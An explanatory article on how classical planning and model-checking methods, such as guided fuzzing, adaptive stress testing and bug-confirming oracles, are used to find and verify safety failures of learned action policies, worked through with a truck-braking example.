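# What classical AI planning contributes to safety analysis of learned agents

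## What is classical planning, and what does it mean for a learned policy to be unsafe?

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out in advance which actions will achieve a stated goal. A planner is a program that takes a written model of a situation (what can vary, what each action does, how things start, what counts as success) and searches it for a course of action. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built one of the best-known planners, STRIPS, at SRI International in 1971. Most of today's languages for writing planning problems descend from its input format, including the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and his colleagues developed in 1998 for an international planning competition.

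Many newer agents instead choose their actions using a learned policy, a function (usually a neural network) trained to pick an action in every state. Since about 2021, a group of planning researchers, many of them at Saarland University in Germany, has used planning's search methods to look for runs in which such a policy fails, or for a proof that no such run exists.

### Planning tasks and how planners search them

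A planning task consists of state variables, actions, one or more start states and a goal. A state assigns each variable one of its possible values. An action has preconditions, which determine when it applies, and effects, which change some variables and leave the rest unchanged. In the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, Nau (2025) uses the example of a robot that carries containers between three loading docks. The action "take" applies only if the robot is carrying nothing and is at the same dock as the container; its effect is that the robot now carries the container. A plan is a sequence of actions, each of which applies in the state that the previous one produced, and it solves the task if the last state satisfies the goal. Classical planning assumes a finite world with a single actor, in which nothing changes by itself, every action has exactly one result and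 the actor can see the whole state. Most real environments break these assumptions, as Nau notes, which is tolerable only where the resulting errors are rare and mild.

Even small tasks have many states. The dock robot has 45 physically possible states with two containers and 767,637 with ten. A planner therefore generates states as the search reaches them instead of listing them all beforehand. It decides where to search next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance from a state to the target. If every action counts equally, the standard algorithm, A*, always continues from the state with the smallest sum of actions taken so far and estimated actions remaining. For the dock robot, the heuristic could be the number of containers still at the wrong dock. Each of them needs at least one "put" action, so this number never overestimates the actions remaining, and with such a heuristic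 A* returns a shortest plan. A* works for any target, so if the goal is a collision, it finds a shortest sequence of actions that leads to one.

In non-deterministic planning, an action can have several outcomes, which the model lists without probabilities. The right next action depends on which outcome occurred, so the solution has to be a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso) calls a plan strong if it reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) also covers strong cyclic plans, which may loop but always have a possible way to finish, and finish only at the goal. Concluding that such a plan will finish requires assuming fairness, which means that every possible outcome of an action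 eventually occurs if the agent tries the action often enough. Questions about avoiding failure do not need this assumption, because any failure that can occur does so after finitely many steps.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a probability for each successor state an action can lead to, and rewards for states or actions. A good policy has a high expected total reward. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov et al., 2025) describes a non-deterministic task as an MDP with unspecified probabilities. Without probabilities, an analysis cannot establish that a failure is rare, but its conclusions also do not depend on measuring them.

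### Why people train policies, and why training guarantees nothing

The main argument for learning is speed. Sardiña (2025), in the course slides *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, contrasts "solvers" such as planners, which can tackle a new problem immediately but must compute each answer from scratch, with "learners", which need experience of related problems first but are fast afterwards. A trained policy chooses an action with a single call to the network, as Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) point out in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, and this suits an agent that has to react in real time. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, add that learning makes most sense where planning is infeasible. They tested policies built with ASNets, a type of network that can let one trained policy generalise over all tasks in a domain.

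The usual way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts by trial and error and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earned reward. In the typical setting that Jain and colleagues describe, reaching the goal earns a positive reward, failing earns a large negative one, and training aims for the highest expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Safety can therefore be traded for other rewards. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, and a faster driving style gains an extra 0.2 points per run but causes a crash once in a thousand runs. The crashes lose an average of 0.1 points per run, so the faster style scores better, and flawless training would produce it. Real training is also flawed because the agent visits some states often and others hardly at all, and nothing in the procedure checks what the network does in the rarely visited ones.

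A learned policy is also hard to check after training. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives two reasons. Established methods for checking sequential decision-making expect hand-coded logic, not logic learned through training. Methods for checking neural networks mostly examine one call at a time, as in image classification, so they miss cases where an action that seems harmless on its own leads to disaster a few steps later. Vinzent and Hoffmann describe the problem as a compound one, because the number of states explodes and even a single decision by the network is hard to analyse.

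### Fail states and unsafe states

Whether a policy is unsafe depends on a failure condition, such as a car touching a wall. A state that satisfies this condition is a fail state. A policy is safe from a given state if no run starting there enters a fail state, whichever outcomes occur. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it, and unsafe if none is. These definitions come from Schmalz and Jain (2026), *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*. The terms are not quite settled in this literature, and Jain and colleagues in places use "unsafe" for a state in which the failure condition already holds. The distinction matters because an agent can be in an unsafe state for some time before it enters a fail state.

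A value function V captures the distinction. It gives each state s the value 0 if s is safe and 1 if it is unsafe:

V(s) = 1, if s is a fail state;

V(s) = min over actions a of [ max over outcomes s′ of a in s of V(s′) ], otherwise.

The maximum selects the worst outcome of an action, and the minimum selects the action whose worst outcome is best. Schmalz and Jain relate this to a two-player game in which one player picks the actions and tries to avoid the fail states forever, while the opponent picks the outcomes and tries to force the play into a fail state. A safe policy is a winning strategy for the first player. To evaluate a particular policy rather than the best possible one, we replace the minimum with the action that policy chooses.

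The formula does not require a policy to reach the goal. Jain and colleagues treat the goal only as a place where a run can end safely, so a policy that never moves may count as perfectly safe. This is deliberate, because the training objective already covers reaching the goal, and testing only for failure is an easier problem than the one the policy had to learn to solve.

### A truck that has to stop in time

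A small example shows how the definitions work. A truck drives along a line. Its state is a pair (p, v), where p is its position and v its speed, both whole numbers and neither below 0. It fails if p exceeds 10. At each step it has three actions:

- "Faster" adds 1 to the speed, or 2 if the truck surges.
- "Hold" keeps the speed as it is.
- "Slower" subtracts 1 from the speed, down to 0.

The truck then moves forward by its new speed. Only "faster" is non-deterministic, and the model does not say how often the truck surges.

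From which states can the truck be certain of stopping in time? If it brakes at every step from speed v, it covers v−1, then v−2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v−1)/2. It therefore comes to rest at position

D = p + v(v−1)/2.

A state (p, v) is safe exactly when D is at most 10. If D is at most 10, constant braking is a safe policy because the truck never gets beyond D. If D is above 10, the truck will eventually fail whatever it does. Braking leaves D unchanged, holding the speed raises it by v, and going faster raises it by more than v, so D stays above 10. While the truck has not yet failed, its speed must be at least 2, since D equals p at speed 0 or 1. Its next speed is therefore at least 1, and it moves forward. The same argument applies at each later step until p passes 10.

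The truck's fastest safe speed is therefore 5 at position 0, 4 up to position 4, 3 up to position 7, 2 up to position 9, and 1 at position 10.

Suppose the policy being tested selects "faster" while p is below 5 and "slower" otherwise. This seems sensible, since the truck begins to brake halfway. In the following run, the truck starts at rest at position 1 and surges once.

| State (p, v) | D | Safe? | What happens next |
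|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | yes | faster, no surge |
| (2, 1) | 2 | yes | faster, no surge |
| (4, 2) | 5 | yes | faster, surge |
| (8, 4) | 14 | no | slower |
| (11, 3) | 14 | fail state | run ends |

At (8, 4), two positions short of the limit, the policy brakes, but every action takes the truck past the limit: braking takes it to 11, holding its speed takes it to 12, and going faster takes it to 13 or 14. Each action therefore has the value 1, so V(8, 4) = 1. One step earlier, at (4, 2), V is still 0 because braking leads to (5, 1), from which the truck can stop. In policy testing, (4, 2) is called a bug, a safe state from which the tested policy can still fail. The decision to go faster there is called a fault, a single choice that can turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

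The policy does not always fail. Without the surge at (4, 2), it continues to (7, 3), (9, 2) and (10, 1) and stops on the last permitted position. From (1, 0) it has five possible runs, depending on when the truck surges, and two of them end in failure. If surges are rare, someone who watches a few dozen runs may well see no failures.

A state can be unsafe well before the failure. When D is 11, a truck that brakes from (5, 4) passes through (8, 3) and (10, 2) and fails only at the third step. We can find such states by setting V to 1 on the fail states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applying the formula for V to all states. The first round raises V to 1 at (10, 2), the second at (8, 3), and the third at (5, 4).

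Starting from 0 matters because the equation can have more than one solution. At (10, 0), both "slower" and "hold" leave the truck where it is, so the equation is V(10, 0) = min(V(10, 0), V(10, 0), 1), which both 0 and 1 satisfy. The correct value is 0, because the truck can stand still forever. Jain and colleagues prove that, in general, repeated updates from 0 arrive at the smallest solution.

The truck example simplifies a benchmark from the same work, the "one-way line", in which a truck picks up packages and must not drive past the ends of its track. In that benchmark, acceleration and braking can both fail. If the brakes in the small example could fail at every attempt, no moving truck would be safe at any position, so the strictness of a worst-case analysis depends on which outcomes the model includes.

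### From model checking to the testing of policies

Planning has long shared methods with model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software. A model checker takes a formal model of a system and a desired property, and explores the reachable states. If the property fails in some state, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a path from a start state to the violation. A plan is also a path through a graph of states, and in the 1990s researchers began to use this similarity. *Planning via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso, 1997) presented MBP, a planner that used symbolic model checking to process whole sets of states at once and could handle non-deterministic effects. *Abstraction in Planning via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Roveri, 1998) added abstraction for domains too large to explore directly. By 2000 the approach was known as planning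 as model checking, which is also the title of Giunchiglia and Traverso's introduction to it, *Planning as Model Checking* (2000).

Verification researchers, in turn, borrowed ideas from search. *Survey on Directed Model Checking* (Edelkamp, Schuppan and colleagues, 2009) traces the use of guided search for errors back to Approver, a tool Jan Hajek wrote in Eindhoven in the second half of the 1970s to verify communication protocols. Approver kept unexplored states in a queue, ordered by a priority computed from the property being tested. In the late 1990s Yang and Dill used A* to validate designs, and Edelkamp and Reffel combined it with symbolic model checking. Edelkamp, Leue and Lluch-Lafuente then built HSF-SPIN, a guided version of the widely used model checker SPIN, and coined the term "directed model checking".

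The motive was practical, because complete exploration was often infeasible and unguided tools could return counterexamples too long to read. *Tutorial on Directed Model Checking* (Edelkamp, Mehler and Jabbar, 2005) describes a faulty model of a telephone exchange for which SPIN produced an error trail of more than 440 messages, while a trail drawn up by hand needed fewer than twenty. *06172 Executive Summary* (Edelkamp, Leue and Visser, 2007), which summarizes a seminar that brought the verification and AI communities together, lists short trails first among the benefits.

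Work on learned policies came later. Through the 2010s, researchers outside planning tested decision-making systems by searching for sequences of disturbances that led to a failure. Steinmetz and colleagues objected that a policy can be blamed this way for a failure that no policy could have prevented, and built their framework around comparing the policy with a better alternative. Vinzent and Hoffmann had meanwhile begun working on verification with a feasibility study on Racetrack, a standard benchmark in which a vehicle has to cross a map without crashing. They described their models in JANI, a language from the model-checking community, and Jain and colleagues used it too. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) reported the only method in its comparison that proved any policy safe. The definitions above come from work on non-deterministic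 tasks in 2025 and 2026.

Across this research, a planner can find runs of a learned policy that end in failure, check whether a different policy would have avoided the failure, locate the decision responsible, prove that no failure is reachable, and guard the policy while it runs. Perspicuous Computing's project *Fast, Safe, and Perspicuous Run-Time Planning*, which involves Saarland University and TU Wien, has much the same aims and adds re-training based on the results of the analysis. Its methods start from a declarative model or a simulator of the environment, which serves the same purpose as the truck's rules.

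## How can search find runs in which a learned policy fails?

The simplest way to look for a failure is to run the policy many times. This is slow for a policy good enough to be worth testing. If the policy fails in one run out of 1,000, then 1,000 independent runs have a 37% chance of showing no failure, and a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Many failures are much rarer, because several unlikely events have to happen in the right order. If a policy fails only when 20 actions in a row have the worse of two equally likely outcomes, the failure will occur in about one in a million random runs.

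A search chooses the events instead of leaving them to chance. To choose well, it needs a measure of how promising a state or run is, so that runs without a failure also provide information. The methods below differ mainly in what they choose (the outcomes of actions, the start state or the simulator's random numbers) and what they measure.

### Choosing the outcomes of actions

Jain and colleagues leave the policy as it is and search over the outcomes of its actions. Their method is a form of fuzzing, which means generating many test runs, usually at random but with a bias towards trouble. A run is built up as follows:

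1. Pick a start state at random.
2. Look up the policy's action there and list every state that the action can lead to.
3. Estimate how far each of these states is from failure, and move to the closest.
4. If several are equally close, look one step further along all the runs the policy could take from here, then another step, until one state is the closest or a fail state turns up.
5. Repeat from the new state until the run reaches a fail state or cannot continue.

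Step 4, a breadth-first lookahead, helps on a plateau, where every successor has the same estimate. In the "one-way line" benchmark, for example, a truck may or may not drop a package as it moves. The truck's position is the same either way, so both outcomes have the same estimated distance to the end of the track, and the search has to go deeper to distinguish them.

Planning heuristics could supply the distance estimate, but the existing ones do not support models written in JANI, so Jain and colleagues used a simple formula. Suppose the failure condition is a linear constraint on the state variables:

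w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ b.

The distance is 0 if the constraint holds and |w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b| otherwise. The distance for "A and B" is the sum of the distances for A and B, and the distance for "A or B" is the smaller of the two.

The truck from the previous section fails when p ≥ 11, or equivalently −p ≤ −11, so while it is still on the track its distance to failure is 11 − p. Starting from (1, 0), the policy goes faster, and the truck reaches (2, 1) without a surge or (3, 2) with one. These states are at distances 9 and 8, so the search chooses (3, 2). The policy goes faster again, and the search chooses (7, 4), at distance 4, over (6, 3), at distance 5. The policy then brakes, but the truck passes through (10, 3) and fails at (12, 2). The search therefore finds a failure on its first guided run, whereas only three runs in eight would fail if a coin flip decided each surge.

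This estimate ignores speed, so it can also mislead the search. Suppose the truck starts at (2, 1). A surge takes it to (5, 3), at distance 6, and without one it reaches (4, 2), at distance 7. The search chooses (5, 3), but at position 5 the policy starts to brake, and the truck stops safely at position 8. The only failing run leads through (4, 2), which the search rejected. A second version of the method draws the next state at random, with probability proportional to e^(−distance). From (2, 1), it moves to (4, 2) 27% of the time, and about 20% of its runs end in failure.

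Jain and colleagues compared five configurations on 13 domains. Three used one-step lookahead, with one selecting the next state uniformly at random, one greedily and one by the weighted draw. The other two used unlimited lookahead, one with greedy selection and one with the weighted draw. Each configuration ran 1,000 times on every benchmark instance. For the eight new domains, they trained neural networks and kept the best-performing one that was still unsafe, so that there were failures to find.

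In seven domains, the distance estimate clearly increased the number of failing runs found. Unlimited lookahead found the most but took by far the most time. The choice between greedy and weighted selection mattered mainly with one-step lookahead. Four other domains were control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which every action has exactly one result. The search therefore had nothing to choose, so all five configurations behaved identically. In the two variants of blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, no configuration found any failure.

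### Choosing the start state

In a deterministic task, a policy has only one run from each state, so a search has to vary the start state. Steinmetz and colleagues did this with random walks, looking for states from which the policy misses the goal or reaches it inefficiently, although a better plan exists.

The fuzzer keeps a pool of test states, initially just the task's normal start state. It repeatedly picks a state from the pool, takes up to five actions from there and adds the resulting state to the pool. It chooses these actions without following the policy, favouring successors from which the policy would need many steps to reach the goal. If the policy never reaches the goal from some successor, the fuzzer stores that state as a test but does not continue from it, since a cluster of neighbouring failures is less informative than a varied set. An optional novelty filter admits a state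 only if it contains a value, or a pair of values, not yet found in any state in the pool.

The bias towards long runs often had a large effect. In the Satellite domain, the share of test states from which the policy missed a reachable goal rose from 17% to 86%, and in Blocksworld it rose from 8.5% to 64%. In Matching Blocksworld, though, it fell from 5.9% to 1.1%. The novelty filter barely changed how many such states the fuzzer found, but it spread them over more separate regions, an average of 7.1 in the Storage domain compared with 1.1 without the filter. The testing took hours, partly because a single call to one of these policies typically took at least 0.2 seconds.

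A long run may simply mean that the task is hard. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, therefore looked at the shape of the run. Each of their three biases compares an earlier state with a later one on the policy's run, and takes the largest value over all such pairs:

- **Loopiness** is the cost of the policy's path between the two states, minus the estimated cost of going back. It is high if the policy has travelled a long way and ended up almost where it was.
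- **Detour** is the cost of the policy's path minus the estimated cost of the cheapest path between the same two states.
- **Surface** is the cost of the policy's path minus the estimated progress towards the goal.

One of the new biases did better than both unbiased walks and the older bias in 8 of 12 domains for ASNets, and in 4 of 6 for policies based on graph neural networks. The gains were often small, and the largest were about ten percentage points. For example, in a domain modelled on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, the share of test states confirmed as bugs rose from 42% to 52%.

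Eisenhut and colleagues also replaced the estimated distances with exact ones where they could compute them. With exact distances, a positive detour or surface value proves that a solvable state is a bug. The exact versions were still generally not much better than the practical ones, and the researchers doubt that new biases would help much. This result covers only random walks of up to five steps, so a different kind of search might make better use of the same information.

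### Looking for the likeliest failure

Guided fuzzing does not account for how probable a failure is. Suppose the truck surges 1% of the time when it goes faster. The failing run that the greedy search found from (1, 0) needs two surges, so its probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The failing run in the previous section needs only one surge, after two steps without one, so its probability is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0098. It is almost 100 times as likely, so an engineer would want to see it first.

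Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that failure is almost always possible in some domains, since an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment. They therefore search for the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …

among runs that end in failure. Here p(x | s) is the probability, or probability density, of disturbance x in state s. An adversary chooses the disturbances and learns from three kinds of reward. Each step earns log p(x | s), so that the sum over a run is the logarithm of the product above. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus. A run that ends without one incurs a penalty equal to its miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. With a large enough bonus, the adversary first tries to cause a failure and then tries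 to make it more likely.

Many simulators hide their internal state, so the adversary in this version controls only the seeds of the random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, which means that the search can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulator and replaying them. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree in which each branch is a seed. It moves down the tree, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update its estimates for the seeds it chose. At a node s that it has visited N(s) times, it either tries a new seed or picks the existing seed x with the largest value of

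Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the average reward after choosing x, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has chosen it. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data and ran 2,000 search iterations on each. In 18 encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react, so the pilot was already below the other aircraft when starting to climb. In others, the pilot first did the opposite of what the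 system advised. Pilots rarely do this, so even the most likely failure a search finds may be implausible.

The same work includes a differential version, which runs the tested system and a baseline in two simulators with the same seeds and rewards the search when only the tested system fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. This partly answers Steinmetz and colleagues' objection about unavoidable failures, because the baseline's success is evidence that the failure was avoidable. That evidence is not conclusive, because the same seeds can produce different disturbances once the two systems act differently.

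*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) later applied the method to software that predicts aircraft trajectories. It found more failures than random simulation or the cross-entropy method, a standard way of sampling rare events, and those failures were more severe and more likely. The newest versions of the method train a reusable adversary instead of starting a new search for each encounter. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained one to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The simulator joins models whose internals may be secret, so the adversary sees only part of the state and uses a recurrent network to retain earlier observations. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, which keeps the encounters realistic.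 The trained adversary worked across different encounters and could still be used with another version of the collision-avoidance system.

### Using an abstract model to decide where to search

Searching for a counterexample to a stated requirement is called falsification. Le, Shefin and colleagues combine it with model checking in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025). They cluster the states in recorded runs and connect the clusters into a graph, with transition probabilities estimated from the recordings. They use a learned risk estimate to mark some clusters as unsafe. The model checker Storm then checks whether the policy's probability of reaching its goal without visiting an unsafe cluster is high enough.

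Even if Storm finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recordings may lack the transitions that lead to one. The second stage therefore starts new runs from the states with the highest estimated risk. It also looks for unfamiliar states by comparing five networks trained on the same recordings. If the networks agree about a state, that state probably resembles the recorded data, so the search alters it to make it less familiar.

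Both stages were run on two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task, with a budget of 100 runs for the search. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The search found 94 in one navigation task and 86 in the other, more than either of two competing searches. In insulin dosing, DRLFuzz, a competing method, found the most violations (100), but they lay much closer to the recorded data. DRLFuzz also found more varied violations in both navigation tasks.

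These counts need some caution because the algorithm records a violation whenever the learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, even if no collision or overdose follows. It can also alter states without checking that the policy could reach them. Le and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of missing a violation, but the proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a state already marked as high-risk. This assumption can be false when the recordings have gaps.

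### Finding different failures

A hundred failing runs may all have the same cause. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should look for failures that differ, and uses quality-diversity search to find them. One such algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a type of behaviour. For a policy that lands a spacecraft, the cell depends on where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling. Each cell holds the start situation that has led to the lowest reward so far. The algorithm makes small changes to stored situations, runs the policy from the changed versions and updates the grid with the results. Another algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour.

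Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests on three tasks and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. They also included MDPFuzz, an established policy fuzzer that favours start situations that lead to unusual sequences of states. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
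| Walking robot | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Spacecraft landing | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi in a grid | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

In the landing task, MAP-Elites also found 189% more types of failing behaviour than random testing. The craft touched down in many different ways, but the runs ended in more similar states than under random testing, possibly because the craft kept hitting the same edge of the landscape afterwards. In the other two tasks, no method differed clearly from random testing in how many types of failing behaviour it found.

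Guiding a search towards unusual behaviour does not always help it find failures. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) describes a reimplementation of MDPFuzz, tested on the four original tasks and three new ones. In most cases the fuzzer found more failures with its novelty guidance switched off. The study's 2025 version also reports severe bugs in the original implementation. Novelty did help Steinmetz and colleagues spread out their test states, so it seems more useful for adding variety than for finding failures.

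### What the searches need, and what an empty search means

None of these methods needs to look inside the policy, but they differ in how much they need from the environment.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Guided fuzzing | A model that lists all outcomes of an action, and a distance to failure |
| Biased random walks | A model of the actions, and estimates of the distance between states or to the goal |
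| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator with controllable seeds or disturbances, and their probabilities; a miss distance helps |
| Abstract model plus search | Recorded runs, a learned risk estimate, and a simulator that can start from a chosen state |
| Quality-diversity search | A simulator with a start state and seed that the tester can set, and a way to describe behaviour |

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) note in *Gimitest* that most simulator interfaces for reinforcement learning do not let the tester set the start state. Their open-source tool wraps any simulator that has the usual step and reset functions, and lets the tester change conditions when those functions are called.

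If 3,000 independent runs, drawn with their real probabilities, show no failure, we can be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000. A guided search that finds no failure does not give us such a bound, because it does not draw runs with their real probabilities. For the 82 aircraft encounters in which their search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The blocksworld result of Jain and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way.

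A tool may also report no failures because it missed them. When Le and colleagues grouped states with a standard clustering method instead of their own, Storm found two violations in one navigation task and none in the other two tasks, although the policies had not changed. When they added a safety component that overrode the navigation policies' risky actions, Storm found no violations, while the search still found 63 and 57. A search that learns to predict where failures lie has a similar weakness. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) presents one such method and acknowledges that its performance depends on how good the initial predictor is.

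*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes testing the hardest tasks first and, if these expose no failure, spreading further tests evenly over all possible inputs. Spreading the tests reduces the risk of missing a region where the policy fails, but ruling out failure requires an analysis that covers every run the policy could produce.

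## How can a planner tell an avoidable failure from an unavoidable one?

A failing run shows that a policy can fail, but not that it could have avoided the failure. Most testing tools use only the recorded run. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a function takes the run and returns 1 if the agent failed, for example by breaking a safety rule, and 0 otherwise. If a test starts the truck at (8, 4), two positions short of the limit with a speed of 4, every policy gets a 1.

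Steinmetz and colleagues argue that this practice makes sense only where the system's design guarantees that failures are avoidable. Elsewhere, the number of failures depends as much on how harsh the tests are as on how good the policy is, and an engineer may spend weeks retraining a policy to prevent failures that training can't fix.

### The gap between the policy and the best policy

Their framework compares the tested policy with the best possible one. Let V(s) be, as before, the best value that any policy can achieve from state s, and let T(s) be the value that the tested policy achieves. Lower values are better. The state s is a bug if

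T(s) > V(s),

and the difference T(s) − V(s) measures how much better the policy could have done. For safety, T(s) is 1 if the tested policy can reach a fail state from s, and 0 otherwise. For the truck's failing run, the values are as follows.

| State (p, v) | T | V | Bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (8, 4) | 1 | 1 | no |
| (11, 3) | 1 | 1 | no |

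Every state up to (4, 2) is a bug, because constant braking would have kept the truck on the track. The policy fails at (8, 4) too, but so would any other policy. A tester who looks only at T would report all five states as bugs.

The state (1, 0) is a bug even though going faster there does no harm, because a bug means that something goes wrong somewhere after the state, not that the next action is a mistake. Judging actions one at a time can miss failures, so Steinmetz and colleagues reject a definition that calls a state a bug only if the action chosen there belongs to no optimal policy. In their example, two states each offer a step to the goal and a step to the other state, and the policy always steps to the other state. Either step is compatible with reaching the goal, since the policy could go on to the goal from there, but together they form an endless loop. Safety does not have this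 problem, because a policy that always picks an action with only safe outcomes never leaves the safe states.

The definition works for any objective that assigns a value to each policy in each state. Steinmetz and colleagues used two in their experiments: reaching the goal wherever possible, and reaching it at the lowest cost.

### Why confirming a bug takes a better solution

In a deterministic task, a tester obtains T(s) by running the policy once. Computing V(s) is much harder because it requires solving the planning problem from s optimally, which is usually infeasible in the tasks people train policies for. Exact algorithms for the safety question exist, but they need more computation as the state space grows. Testers therefore use test oracles, procedures that confirm some bugs and may miss others.

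Planning research offers many ways to bound V(s). An optimistic bound L(s), such as the dock robot's count of misplaced containers, is never worse than the true value, and a pessimistic bound U(s) is never better. Any actual plan supplies a pessimistic bound. Optimistic bounds often take little computation, but Steinmetz and colleagues prove that they cannot expose bugs by themselves.

Suppose the policy needs 12 actions from s. If a planner finds a plan with 10 actions, s is a bug, and the gap is at least 2. Suppose instead that the planner's best plan has 15 actions, while a heuristic proves that at least 7 are necessary. The true minimum then lies between 7 and 12, since the policy's own run shows that 12 are enough. It may be exactly 12, in which case there is no bug. A stronger heuristic that raises the 7 to 11 leaves this possibility open. In general, whenever U(s) is at least T(s),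 we have

L(s) ≤ V(s) ≤ T(s) ≤ U(s),

so V(s) = T(s) is consistent with everything the bounds reveal. Only if U(s) < T(s) do they confirm a bug, and then U(s) amounts to a better solution than the policy's.

Comparing s with a second state s₀ might seem to help. If the policy's cost rises from s₀ to s by more than the optimal cost possibly could, the policy must be doing something wrong at s. The optimal cost can rise by at most U(s) − L(s₀), so the test is

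T(s) − T(s₀) > U(s) − L(s₀).

But T(s₀) is at least L(s₀), because no policy can do better than an optimistic bound. Adding T(s₀) to both sides then gives T(s) > U(s), which is the condition that already confirmed the bug without s₀. Steinmetz and colleagues show the same for the only other comparison that such bounds allow, in which the optimal cost falls by more than the policy's cost does.

An optimistic bound can still show that s is not a bug, because if L(s) = T(s), the policy's behaviour is optimal. The safety equivalent is a proof that s is unsafe. The bound can also speed up the search for a better plan by discarding partial plans that can no longer beat the policy. But confirming that a failure was avoidable requires finding a way to avoid it, such as braking from (4, 2) to stop the truck at position 5.

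### What the search-based oracles confirmed

Steinmetz and colleagues tried several such procedures on ASNets policies in ten planning domains. They used only tasks the policy could solve from the normal start state, and took the other test states from the random walks described earlier. Their lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from a test state and then hands control back to the policy. If the policy now reaches the goal, or reaches it with a better plan, the test state was a bug. A second oracle passes the policy's plan to Aras, a tool that improves existing plans.

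In some domains the agent can undo the effects of every action, so the goal is reachable from every state and every failure to reach it is a bug. For three domains with dead ends (states from which the goal is unreachable), the researchers wrote a special-purpose procedure that decides exactly which states are solvable. The table covers the test states from which the policy failed to reach the goal.

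| Domain | Goal was reachable (bugs) | Lookahead confirmed a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% |
| Storage | 100% | 88.5% |
| Satellite | 100% | 88.2% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% |
| Scanalyzer | 100% | 40.7% |
| VisitAll | 100% | 19.8% |
| Floortile | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% |

In the tenth domain, Gripper, the policy never missed the goal. The last three rows strongly support the original objection. In an average Spanner task, the policy failed from about 140 of the 143 test states, and none of these failures was avoidable. A pass-or-fail test would have made this policy look like one of the worst in the collection.

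No oracle was best in every domain at detecting plans that reached the goal but were suboptimal. In Gripper, Aras improved 90% of the policy's plans and lookahead improved 15%, but in Blocksworld lookahead improved 49% and Aras 20%. A third method, which returned to the start of the random walk and ran the policy from there, never confirmed more than 5% as bugs. The true share of bugs is unknown because optimal planning was infeasible on most of these tasks.

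### Comparing a state with an easier one

Search takes a lot of computation. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, avoid it by adapting metamorphic testing, a technique for software whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should affect the output predictably, then checks whether it does. To test a policy, the tester makes the situation easier. If the policy copes with the original situation but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable.

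In the truck example, the tested policy stops safely at position 6 when it starts from (5, 2), but it can fail from (4, 2). TheState (4, 2) is easier because the truck has the same speed and one more position to spare, so any actions that keep it on the track from (5, 2) also do so from (4, 2). The failure is therefore avoidable, which makes (4, 2) a bug. Given this comparison between the states, running the policy is enough to find the bug. This is consistent with the result about bounds, because the policy's successful run from (5, 2) provides a solution that also works from (4, 2).

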